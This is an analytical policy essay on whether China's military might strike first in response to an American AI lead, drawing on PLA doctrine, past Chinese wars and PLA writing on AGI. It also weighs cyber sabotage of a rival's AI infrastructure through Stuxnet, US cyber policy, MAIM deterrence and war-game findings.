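The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, already faces a US lead in AI, while a Chinese lead is hypothetical. China's official strategy promises not to strike first, but PLA officers define a first strike loosely, and China has started hostilities several times since 1949.

### What counts as a first blow

China calls its military strategy active defense. Mao Zedong summed it up in 1955 by saying "we will never be the first to initiate a war" (quoted in Fravel 2018, *Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity*). The government still promises that China will not attack unless attacked. But active defense combines a defensive strategy with offensive operations and tactics, so once a war has begun, Chinese forces may attack first in any battle.

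The promise therefore depends on when a war begins. Chinese officers discuss this in *The Science of Military Strategy*, a series of textbooks from the PLA's two leading academic institutions. The Academy of Military Science's 2001 edition distinguishes a political "first shot" from a tactical one. It argues that if another country or organization violates China's sovereignty or territorial integrity, it has fired the political first shot, and China may then fire the first tactical shot. A declaration of independence by Taiwan would clearly qualify as a political first shot. China's legislature took a similar position in the Anti-Secession Law of 2005, which authorizes force if Taiwan secedes or if the chances of peaceful unification run out.

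The US Defense Department reads active defense even more broadly. In several annual reports on the Chinese military, its analysts wrote that China would feel justified in using force once it decided that an opponent had damaged or intended to damage its strategic interests. Almost any hostile policy could meet that test. This interpretation may be too broad, since American analysts have reasons to assume the worst.

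Senior officers use the PLA National Defense University's *Science of Military Strategy* (2020) as an authoritative study reference, so it is good evidence of what the PLA teaches them. But such textbooks aren't orders, and the Anti-Secession Law and the government's defense white papers are better evidence of what China's leaders have committed themselves to.

An American lead in AI would not be a first shot under the 2001 definition, because developing a better model in the United States does not violate another country's territory. American sabotage of a Chinese data center would count as a first shot. Active defense readily allows preemptive attacks and responses to provocation, but preventive war fits it less well, since the rival may not have done anything yet. This is a weak safeguard, because a government that wants a war can usually find some act to respond to.

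### Attacking early and keeping control

PLA writers stress seizing the initiative at the start of a war, above all in information operations. They expect the side that first blinds the other's sensors and disrupts its networks to gain the advantage in the air and at sea. One Chinese author advises sparing no effort to gain the initiative once armed conflict is inevitable. In *Sunzi the Military Classics and the Chinese way of war by punishment*, Stevens (2026) sees a similar preference in China's ancient military texts and in its conduct under the Communist Party. He describes a surprise first blow with overwhelming force, followed by a withdrawal once the enemy has learned its lesson.

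The PLA can attack early and still keep its promise to strike second if politicians decide when a war has begun and commanders decide how to fight it. But the two conflict if the first hours could settle the war, because a PLA that waited for the enemy to strike might lose the satellites and networks it needed to respond. Chinese generals faced this problem in December 1992, when they met to discuss a new strategy. They kept the rule of striking only after the enemy has struck. But Zhang Wannian, the chief of the general staff, also proposed highly mobile units and advanced weapons, which he called "fists" and "assassin's maces", so that China could take control of a crisis at once. Officers with forces like these have a strong reason to look for a political act by the enemy that they can count as the first shot.

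PLA writers also discuss controlling escalation. They call this war control, and it means that leaders should manage when a war starts, how far it spreads and when it ends. An earlier CNAS report on how China de-escalates conflicts cites researchers who found that Chinese work on controlling escalation was "undertheorized" through 2005, with especially little on whether the PLA's own doctrine could cause accidental escalation. The researchers expected more such writing to follow.

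That gap was serious because a surprise attack on an opponent's information systems is hard to keep limited. The United States uses some of the same satellites to direct conventional forces and to warn of a nuclear attack. An American president who lost them might respond before knowing whether China had meant only to teach a lesson.

According to Breaking Defense, the China analyst Larry Wortzel said China was more likely to launch a massive preemptive strike in a crisis because it thought it was much weaker than the United States. If he was right, a growing American lead in AI could make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous even if nobody in Beijing had considered preventive war, though weakness would also give China a good reason to avoid the crisis. Wortzel was discussing an American battle plan that the Pentagon renamed in 2015, and China's forces have become much stronger since then.

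### How Chinese officers chose their strategies

Fravel finds that China adopted nine military strategies between 1949 and 2014, three of which were major changes. Each major change came after wars fought by China or other countries had shown that armies were fighting in a new way.

| Year | Wars that prompted the change | War the PLA prepared for | Main way of fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Second World War and Korea | American landing in the northeast | Coastal fortifications, with mobile forces to counterattack |
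| 1980 | Arab-Israeli War of 1973 | Soviet armored invasion | Layered fixed defenses, with limited counterattacks |
| 1993 | Gulf War of 1991 | Short war, most likely over Taiwan | Joint operations with advanced weapons |

The second condition in Fravel's account is that the party's leaders must agree. When they do, they leave military affairs to senior officers, who are party members and unlikely to choose a strategy that the party dislikes. When they are divided, the officers get drawn into politics. By 1974, General Su Yu was arguing that China's strategy could not stop Soviet tanks, but the PLA did not replace it until Deng Xiaoping won the struggle to succeed Mao. In 1991, the Gulf War convinced China's generals that they were unprepared for modern war. But the party had split after the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, and the generals could not change the strategy until the party's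 leaders reunited in 1992.

The exception was in 1964, when Mao himself imposed a strategy of "luring the enemy in deep", which meant letting an invader take territory and then wearing him down. Fravel argues that Mao had little interest in the strategy's military merits and wanted a reason to attack the party's economic planners, whom he suspected of following the Soviet example.

These cases fit poorly with Posen's organizational theory, which predicts that officers will choose the offensive if civilians leave them alone. In 1955 Marshal Peng Dehuai, who ran China's military affairs, learned in Moscow that the Soviet Union was moving toward a strategy of striking first. He thought this would be a disaster for China and hurried to put a defensive strategy in writing. In 1980 civilians again left the generals largely alone, and the generals again chose to defend fixed positions. They also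 accepted cuts that shrank the PLA from more than 6 million soldiers in 1979 to 3.2 million in 1987, which is hard to explain if armies mainly want to grow.

But an army that expected to fight the United States or the Soviet Union with obsolete weapons could not realistically attack either. The strategy of 1993 is a fairer test of the organizational theory, because Taiwan was an opponent China could hope to beat. This time the officers moved toward what Admiral Liu Huaqing called "short and decisive mobile operations". The theory predicts this, but the party's determination to keep Taiwan from becoming independent would also explain it. Each of the three strategies also gave the PLA a reason to ask for modern equipment, so its leaders could pursue the army's interests without an offensive doctrine.

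The PLA adopted these changes without civilians having to force any of them. Su Yu spent years pressing for a new idea, whereas Posen expects armies to resist such ideas. Fravel adds that the PLA developed a professional outlook under tight political control, which Huntington thought unlikely.

The party let generals decide how to fight, but its leaders decided whether to fight. Fravel writes that under Mao, only Mao himself, or Premier Zhou Enlai with his approval, decided on the use of force. The party has never let generals take charge of nuclear strategy either, and relies on its own leaders and on civilian scientists. If Xi Jinping came to see American AI as a threat to China's nuclear weapons, he would probably treat it as a matter for the party's leaders too.

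### Four times China struck first

China's past conduct is better evidence than its textbooks of whether it will keep its promise. The table lists four occasions on which Chinese forces attacked first. The Chinese government described the attacks on India and Vietnam as counterattacks in self-defense.

| Case | What came before | Preventive or preemptive? | What officers advised |
|---|---|---|---|
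| Korea, 1950 | American-led forces neared China's border | Largely preventive | Divided |
| India, 1962 | Indian troops moved into disputed areas | Partly preemptive | Apparently in favor |
| Soviet border, 1969 | Clashes between patrols | Mainly a warning | Regional officers proposed the ambush |
| Vietnam, 1979 | Vietnam allied with Moscow and invaded Cambodia | Mainly punitive, partly preventive | Staff officers favored a larger attack |

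In October 1950 the United States was fighting North Korea and had not attacked China. Peng Dehuai argued that if the Americans reached the Yalu River, they could find a pretext to invade whenever they liked. This was a preventive argument, because he was worried about China's later position. But Lin Biao, who had won the civil war in Manchuria, doubted that China should fight and declined to lead the troops, citing his health. Some generals on the border wanted to wait because they had few antiaircraft guns. Mao was determined to intervene. In the fighting that followed, as many as ten Chinese soldiers died for every American, according to a figure Fravel cites.

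The attack on India is the strongest candidate for a preemptive attack. In early October 1962, Indian soldiers tried to push Chinese troops off a disputed ridge, and Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru said publicly that he had told the army to clear them out. China attacked on October 20, but along the whole border, which was far more than it needed to do to hold the ridge. A month later it declared a ceasefire and pulled back. Chinese memoirs describe staff officers supporting the attack, though Mao and a few colleagues made the decision.

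In January 1969, PLA officers in the border province of Heilongjiang proposed ambushing a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao Island. Beijing approved the plan, and the PLA carried it out on March 2. The aim seems to have been to stop the Soviet Union from bullying China along the border. Instead, Moscow hinted that it might attack China's nuclear sites, and by October China's leaders were so worried that most of them left Beijing. This is the clearest evidence that Chinese leaders can misjudge how a stronger opponent will respond to a limited attack.

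Fravel notes that Deng Xiaoping pushed for the attack on Vietnam. The general staff first considered a small operation against a Vietnamese border unit. As Vietnam prepared to invade Cambodia, most of the officers involved decided that such a raid would achieve too little and recommended a bigger one. Betts found the same tendency in American officers. China withdrew within a month, after its troops performed badly.

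The pattern Stevens describes fits India and Vietnam well, but not Korea, where Chinese troops fought for almost three years. None of the four cases supports the idea that generals push China into large wars. Mao and Deng were the main advocates of war in 1950 and 1979, and the one attack that officers proposed was an ambush on a small island.

The political scientist Thomas Christensen has argued that Chinese leaders tend to use force, even against stronger opponents, when they think they are about to lose an opportunity. If he is right, their forecasts are a better guide to the risk of war than their promise to strike second. But all four fights were close to China's borders, and none was an attempt to stop a rival from developing a technology. On this record, an American lead in AI would be most dangerous if it convinced China's leaders that they would soon lose their chance to take Taiwan.

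### What Chinese officers write about AI

PLA writers expect AI and autonomous weapons to dominate future battlefields, according to *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021). They call this "intelligentized" or intelligent warfare. The shift to this kind of warfare is officially the third stage of the PLA's modernization, after mechanization and the adoption of information technology. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, RAND, 2026), which draws on more than 100 articles from 16 journals linked to the PLA, describes the shift as a top priority of Xi's. The PLA hopes it will help China match or exceed American military power by the middle of the century.

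In their 2019 defense white paper, Chinese officials said the PLA lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. They warned of "technology surprise" and a growing gap between generations of technology, and called for more investment in modernization.

Senior officers also present AI as a way to close the gap. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, called it a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors, according to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. An officer who believes this expects China's position to improve, so he has little reason to recommend preventive war and good reason to ask for funding. His optimism could turn into alarm, though, if the United States kept pulling ahead after China had invested.

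The war with Iran has made the requests more urgent. Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* describes a commentary in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper, on how the United States and Israel had used AI at every step from analyzing intelligence to assessing the damage. The commentator called this a turning point and urged the PLA to adopt AI faster. Fravel's theory would predict a similar response, since the PLA has previously rewritten its strategy after watching other countries' wars. It would also predict that the change will have to wait if the party's leaders are divided.

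The newspaper also ran a more cautious article on 31 December 2024, which warned that AI must remain a tool under human judgment and could not replace commanders, according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). Other PLA writers worry about unreliable data, loss of control and unintended escalation.

### Two officers on AGI

The most relevant Chinese text is *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu 2025), a full-page article that *PLA Daily* printed in January 2025. Rong and Hu are both at the PLA's National Defense University. Hu Xiaofeng was a major general and designed the PLA's first large computer war-gaming system. The two think AGI would do much more than improve existing weapons, because it would speed up science itself. They expect it to make autonomous weapons strong in attack and hard to defend against.

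They also conclude, as Van Evera would fear, that if AGI favors the attacker, the best defense is to strike first, which would upset the offense-defense balance and make war more likely. They present this as a danger and do not recommend striking first. They add that AGI could make leaders overconfident enough to gamble, and that a country with no experience of AGI could easily overestimate what its enemy can do. But they end by urging readers to learn how to guard against a surprise attack by an adversary using AGI. An officer who took seriously both this advice and the claim that striking first is the best defense could conclude that China should attack first if it expected such an attack.

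That would be preemption. Rong and Hu do not suggest attacking a country because it is ahead in AI, or bombing the data centers its AI depends on, and neither does any other Chinese officer or official quoted above. This is only modest evidence of restraint, because a government is unlikely to publish a plan for preventive war in a newspaper. The PLA's wartime planning also covers critical infrastructure, and some of its writers want planners to study that infrastructure in peacetime. The PLA could therefore probably find ways to attack data centers if Xi asked.

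It is also hard to tell how many officers share these concerns. Editors at *PLA Daily* check that articles agree with military and party positions, so the article shows that officers are allowed to discuss these dangers in public, but not that their views are policy. The article's English translator found no visible follow-up and notes that PLA writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as buying and using Chinese models.

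The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, which adds to the uncertainty. An American who reads a Chinese industrial policy document could mistake a plan to spread ordinary AI through the economy for a race to AGI. Rong and Hu avoided the problem by using the English abbreviation.

### What Xi might hear

The PLA would most likely describe a US lead as a reason to spend more and move faster. Its leaders have already done so in public, and this framing suits the organization's interests and fits the party's belief that China is rising. The US Defense Department describes the race in much the same way, although it thinks the United States is ahead.

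The advice could change if China's leaders believed that the United States could soon use AI to find and destroy China's nuclear weapons. PLA officers could then argue that an American attack was a matter of time, and their training would push them toward hitting American information systems early. Fearon doubts that AGI could make such a first strike reliable, but this is reassuring only if Chinese officers share that doubt, and Rong and Hu expect people to overestimate an enemy's AGI.

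An officer might also argue that taking Taiwan, or at least stopping its exports, would slow the Americans down, since the island makes most of the world's advanced chips. In January 2026 the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, Lin Junyang, acknowledged that American labs had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones. The motive for such a war would be preventive, but China could justify it as a matter of sovereignty, so the promise to strike second would hardly restrain it. But China also depends on chips from abroad, and a war could easily destroy the factories.

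Xi may not hear a frank assessment of any of this, including whether a strike would work. The only general left on the Central Military Commission has a background in discipline, and officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to tell Xi what he seems to want to hear. Mao, by contrast, heard serious objections from his generals in 1950 before he overruled them.

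## Cyberattack as an option against a rival's AI infrastructure

A leader who feared a rival's AI but did not want a war would probably ask for a quiet way to slow it down, and a cyberattack would be an obvious answer. President George W. Bush faced a similar choice over Iran in 2006, when, according to David Sanger of the *New York Times*, he wanted an alternative to bombing its nuclear sites or letting the program go ahead. General James Cartwright, who had set up a small cyber unit in the US Strategic Command, joined intelligence officials in proposing what became Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. The United States and Israel reportedly built it together, and American officials hoped it would also keep Israel from bombing Iran.

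### Why officers might offer it first

A cyberattack can succeed without killing anyone, and the attacker can deny it. A government could also reverse some of its effects if the rival agreed to talk. Most governments treat cyberattacks as less than war. Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's civilian head of cyber policy, told Congress in *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton* that cyber operations could have strategic effects "without boots on the ground" and give the president more options at every stage of a conflict.

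Cyber units also prepare in peacetime, since getting into a well-defended network can take months or years. If they already have access when a crisis begins, they can offer the president an option at once; otherwise they may have none. In 2011 American officials considered opening the air campaign against Libya with a cyberattack on its air defenses. They dropped the idea, partly because they doubted that anyone could prepare the attack in time. Some military officers also opposed it because they feared setting a precedent.

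Secret access to a rival's systems can disappear when the rival updates its software, so officers who have it may want to use it while it lasts. Civilians can hardly check how soon this small window of opportunity will close. But using the access usually exposes it, which is a reason to save it for something more important.

### From defend forward to the 2026 strategy

A directive that President Obama signed in 2012 required the president's approval for cyber operations likely to have serious consequences. The rules loosened in 2018. Cyber Command, the military's main cyber organization, adopted "persistent engagement", a policy of contesting opponents in cyberspace every day instead of waiting for a major attack. The Defense Department announced that it would "defend forward" by disrupting hostile cyber activity at its source, even when that activity fell short of armed conflict.

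Two legal changes in 2018 made cyberattack a practical option for the US military. President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which relaxed the rules on using cyber weapons (The Record, *DOD cyber policy nominee vows to ‘revaluate’ offensive cyber guardrails*). The text is secret, but officials have said it lets the president delegate authority for some operations to the defense secretary. Congress also classed secret military cyber operations as a traditional military activity, so they don't need the special presidential approval that covert action requires. Sutton, the Defense Department's cyber policy nominee, credited these changes with making the department's offensive posture possible (DefenseScoop, 2025). At her confirmation hearing, she suggested it was time to reassess them.

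The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (March 2026) calls for defeating adversaries before they breach American networks and for responding outside cyberspace too. The "defend forward" policy already meant acting first, so RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?* overstates the change when it treats this preemptive disruption as a major departure from earlier strategies. RSIS (2026), a commentary from Singapore, more plausibly dates the aggressive turn to 2018 and describes the new strategy as going further.

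The strategy's passages on AI are mostly about protecting American data centers and adopting AI tools. They also include a promise to "frustrate the spread" of foreign AI platforms that censor or spy on their users, but they don't mention disabling the computers those platforms run on. Ferren points out in *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran, and the Threats* that the strategy never mentions China, and adds that the administration put off sanctions over one Chinese hacking campaign to protect trade talks.

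The White House strategy does not specify who may approve an operation. But Rudd (2026), who commands both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), told senators in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* that the strategy gives his forces "additional operational latitude". That latitude is hard to find in the public text, so he may have been thinking of classified orders. Sutton's office supervises cyber policy, money and personnel, but by law she does not direct operations, which follow the usual chain of command.

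A president would almost certainly want to decide personally whether to sabotage a major Chinese AI project. Getting into its network beforehand might need much less approval, since that can be treated as ordinary spying. The president could then be choosing from options that officers had prepared under standing authority, much as Kennedy had to choose among plans others had written.

Civilians can also hold the military back. Officials said in early 2025 that Defense Secretary Hegseth had paused Cyber Command's offensive operations against Russia, although the Pentagon later denied it. *Defense Secretary Hegseth pauses the Pentagon's offensive cyberoperations against Russia* notes that the order did not cover the CIA or the NSA, which have their own programs.

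In August 2026 Trump let government agencies hire private companies to disrupt the networks of foreign criminals. The policy does not authorize attacks on Chinese AI companies. According to SC Media's *Trump allows private companies to conduct cyber operations against criminals* (2026), it covers only criminal organizations, excludes those directly linked to foreign governments, and forbids anything that would count as an armed attack under international law.

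### China's Cyberspace Force and Volt Typhoon

Xi Jinping created the PLA's Cyberspace Force in April 2024, when he broke up a larger organization that had handled space, cyber and electronic warfare. The new force answers directly to the Central Military Commission. Rudd describes China's cyber force as substantial and says capable Chinese technology companies support it.

The best-known Chinese preparations for a cyberattack are the Volt Typhoon intrusions, which Microsoft and American agencies made public in 2023. In 2024 the agencies reported that the hackers had been inside some networks for at least five years. Their targets included communications, energy, transport and water systems, many of which had little value for spying. Sutton thinks China wants to be able to disrupt military logistics and delay American deployments. In public, American officials usually call the hackers state-sponsored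 without naming the organization that runs them, so they may not belong to the Cyberspace Force.

China denies responsibility, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting and connected them to American support for Taiwan. If so, the hackers were probably preparing for a war over Taiwan, not trying to hold back American AI. But AI companies depend on some of the same services, so China might be able to use its access against them too.

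Such access may cause less disruption than attackers hope. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game in which the Chinese side concentrated its first attacks on West Coast ports. The attacks disrupted the ports for about three to five days, while railways and airports kept working.

### Do cyber commands favor the offensive?

Cyber Command has gained from its mission. In 2005 the Air Force declared cyberspace one of its domains and began work on a cyber command, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Four years later Defense Secretary Robert Gates created a joint command instead. Rudd now controls nearly $4 billion of the defense budget and says his forces are too small for the threat. They carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, 25 percent more than the year before, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). According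 to Otto's *Pentagon cyber chief* (2026), Sutton said in September that requests for cyber operations far exceeded what the forces could carry out.

Posen's three reasons why militaries favor attack don't apply equally well to Cyber Command. His argument about autonomy fits best, since delegated authority lets commanders act with less civilian review. The argument about money is weaker, because Cyber Command can also request funding for work other than attack. It runs and defends the department's networks, and in 2025 it sent teams abroad more than two dozen times to look for intruders in other countries' systems. The argument about predictability is weaker still, because an attacker often can't predict how a complicated foreign network will react.

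Some of the strongest language about offense comes from civilians. Sutton told Congress that a purely defensive posture was "no longer sufficient". In September, officials were previewing a Pentagon cyber strategy that would emphasize offensive operations (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*). General Rudd's statement, by contrast, is largely about defending networks and supporting other commands.

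Cyber Command also has reasons to refuse to attack Chinese AI. If an attack exposed the NSA's access, that agency, which Rudd also leads, could lose a valuable source of intelligence. Ferren doubts that Cyber Command can run separate offensive campaigns while supporting military operations in Iran and elsewhere. The Pentagon resisted chasing drug smugglers in the 1980s for similar reasons.

Attackers may not have the upper hand in cyberspace. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, argues that the balance depends on the skills of the organizations involved and on what each side is trying to do. In her view, attackers succeed mainly because defenders manage their systems badly and because attackers often have simpler goals. Stealing a file is easier than keeping a large industrial process from working. If she is right, a president can infer little from successful break-ins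 about whether his cyber forces could stop a well-protected AI project.

AI could shift this balance, though nobody knows how far or in which direction. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) treats cyber offense against cyber defense as one of four contests that AI may change. Its advice to the US military includes making more use of cyber resilience, the ability to keep functioning under attack. Sutton expects the countries that adopt AI first to gain an advantage.

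### What Stuxnet achieved

Stuxnet is the best test of whether a cyberattack can hold back a rival's technology, because international inspectors, who regularly counted the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, could see some of the results. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges there around the end of 2009, and most analysts attribute this to Stuxnet. Sanger reported that about 5,000 were running at the time.

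Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program vary widely. Officials in the Obama administration put the delay at 18 months to two years. In January 2011 Meir Dagan, the departing head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, said Iran could not build a bomb before 2015. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the expansion of the Natanz enrichment plant in 2010 but had not stopped Iran from accumulating enriched uranium. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) considered the evidence of serious damage circumstantial and noted that Iran's enrichment capacity grew during the attack.

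These people were partly measuring different things: broken centrifuges, the output of enriched uranium and the date of a possible bomb. A change in one need not change the others. Iran had installed more centrifuges than it was using, so it could lose a thousand and still produce as much as before. Dagan's forecast also reflected sanctions, other sabotage and Iran's technical problems. Any estimate of delay depends on how fast the program would have advanced without the attack, and Iran's centrifuges were an old design that often broke down without sabotage. The officials who gave the longer estimates worked for the governments that had reportedly carried out the attack, so they had an interest in its success.

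Slayton estimated that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. But she also thought each side valued what was at stake at about a hundred times what it spent, so the expense probably didn't matter much to either.

Even a short delay can be worthwhile if a government uses the time, for example to negotiate. Iran accepted limits on enrichment in 2015, though nobody can show that Stuxnet contributed to this. American bombers still attacked the Natanz enrichment site in 2025.

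### What a delay would buy

An AI program should generally be harder to delay than Iran's enrichment program was. Iran enriched most of its uranium at one known plant, Natanz, whereas an AI developer can spread its work across many data centers. It can also keep backups of its models elsewhere, so if an attack destroyed one copy, the developer would lose only the work done since the last backup. Its researchers would still know how to build the system.

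Suppose an AI program has nine months of work left, spread evenly over five sites, and progresses in proportion to its available computing power. If copies of its work survive, an attack delays the program by the share of computing power lost multiplied by the time it takes to restore that power.

| Effect of the attack | Computing power lost | Time to restore it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site stops | 20% | 3 months | 0.6 months |
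| All five sites stop | 100% | 1 month | 1 month |
| Two sites lose their chips | 40% | 12 months | 4.8 months |

The attacks that are easiest to reverse delay a rival the least. Only lasting physical damage causes a long delay, and the victim is most likely to treat that as an act of war. Damage to chips matters most because they are hard to replace, especially for China. Secret sabotage could cause a longer delay than the table indicates if the victim spent months looking for an ordinary fault. But it could also leave the rival relying on an AI system with hidden defects, which might be more dangerous than the system it had planned to build.

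The rival can retaliate in kind. If each side delays the other by three months, the gap between them stays the same. A state that is behind gains nothing from such an exchange, unless it wants everyone to slow down.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal for sabotaging AI is meant largely to slow everyone down. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power will let a rival build AI vastly better than people at nearly everything, because the rival could use it to dominate the others or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Each state should therefore expect the others to sabotage any reckless bid for dominance, and hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

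"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of responses to a rival's AI project, from spying through secret sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centers and wider hostilities. It argues that cyberattacks would usually be enough. To keep the standoff between rivals stable, it recommends that governments make their intentions clear, place data centers far from cities, and accept inspections so that nobody attacks ordinary commercial AI by mistake. It also recommends that states agree not to bury or fortify their largest AI facilities.

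The claim that great powers will not accept a large disadvantage is the weakest part of the argument. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Bertrand Russell's proposal to attack the Soviet Union and American discussions about crippling China's nuclear program as evidence that leaders consider preventive action. In both cases the United States decided to accept the danger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) offers better precedents, in which governments sabotaged nuclear programs: Iran's with Stuxnet, North Korea's with American cyberattacks, and Germany's with Allied raids in the Second World War. But none of these three countries could have retaliated as China or the United States could today.

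*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also says that MAIM would require each side to see what the other is doing and be able to disrupt it. Both conditions could fail as AI companies improve their security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

Mazarr objects that a state that moved quickly enough could finish its AI system before a rival attacked, then use the system to prevent the attack. The threat of attack would therefore encourage speed and secrecy. It would also make both sides nervous. An earlier commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each government would watch the other's progress with near paranoia.

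The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also misleading. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses as a case of rivals wisely agreeing to stay vulnerable. But the treaty mainly left each country's population vulnerable to retaliation, while submarines and hardened silos protected many of its missiles. Mazarr argues that this ability to strike back kept the peace by making a first strike pointless. MAIM would leave the AI projects themselves exposed, which is closer to a situation where each side could destroy the other's missiles on the ground. Strategists have long considered that situation especially likely to end in war.

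Mutual sabotage could still happen without anyone recommending it. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does. The economies of the United States and China would grow most if the two countries cooperated, but in a single round each sabotages the other. Repeated rounds and the possibility of preemptive strikes make the model less stable. The model supports the prediction that states will be tempted to sabotage each other's AI, but it does not support the hope that the result will be safe.

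MAIM would also give cyber commands a permanent mission of watching foreign AI projects and staying ready to attack them. An organization that wants money and autonomy would have good reasons to accept it. The commands' officers would help judge when a project had become threatening enough to attack.

### Cyberattacks in a crisis

War games generally suggest that cyberattacks are less likely to start a war than people fear. *Cyber and Crisis Escalation* (Schneider, 2017) reviewed games held at the US Naval War College from 2011 to 2016. Players were reluctant to launch cyberattacks before fighting began, and they seldom responded with force to cyberattacks against them. *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) similarly found that cyber options could help players respond to a rival without escalating.

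The public seems to feel the same way. In survey experiments that Kreps and Schneider published in 2019, Americans were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for other attacks they judged about as serious.

A successful attack on a leading AI project might not get such a mild response, because the victim could think its future depended on the project. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), *Infinite Potential*, describes RAND exercises in which players advised on a crisis over AGI. Players who believed that the first country to get AGI would have an advantage favored a more aggressive American response. They might well be as aggressive in defending their own AGI project.

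The closest parallel to a cyberattack on a rival's AI infrastructure is probably one on its nuclear forces. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a game with 580 players in which some teams had a way into the enemy's nuclear command system and some had a weakness in their own. Fear of being hacked did not drive players to use nuclear weapons first, but it encouraged some to automate their forces or give commanders launch authority in advance. The greater danger came from players who trusted their own cyber weapon too much and therefore attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. A general who promises a president that a cyberattack will quietly stop a rival's AI could encourage the same overconfidence, and the president would have few ways to test the promise before giving the order.
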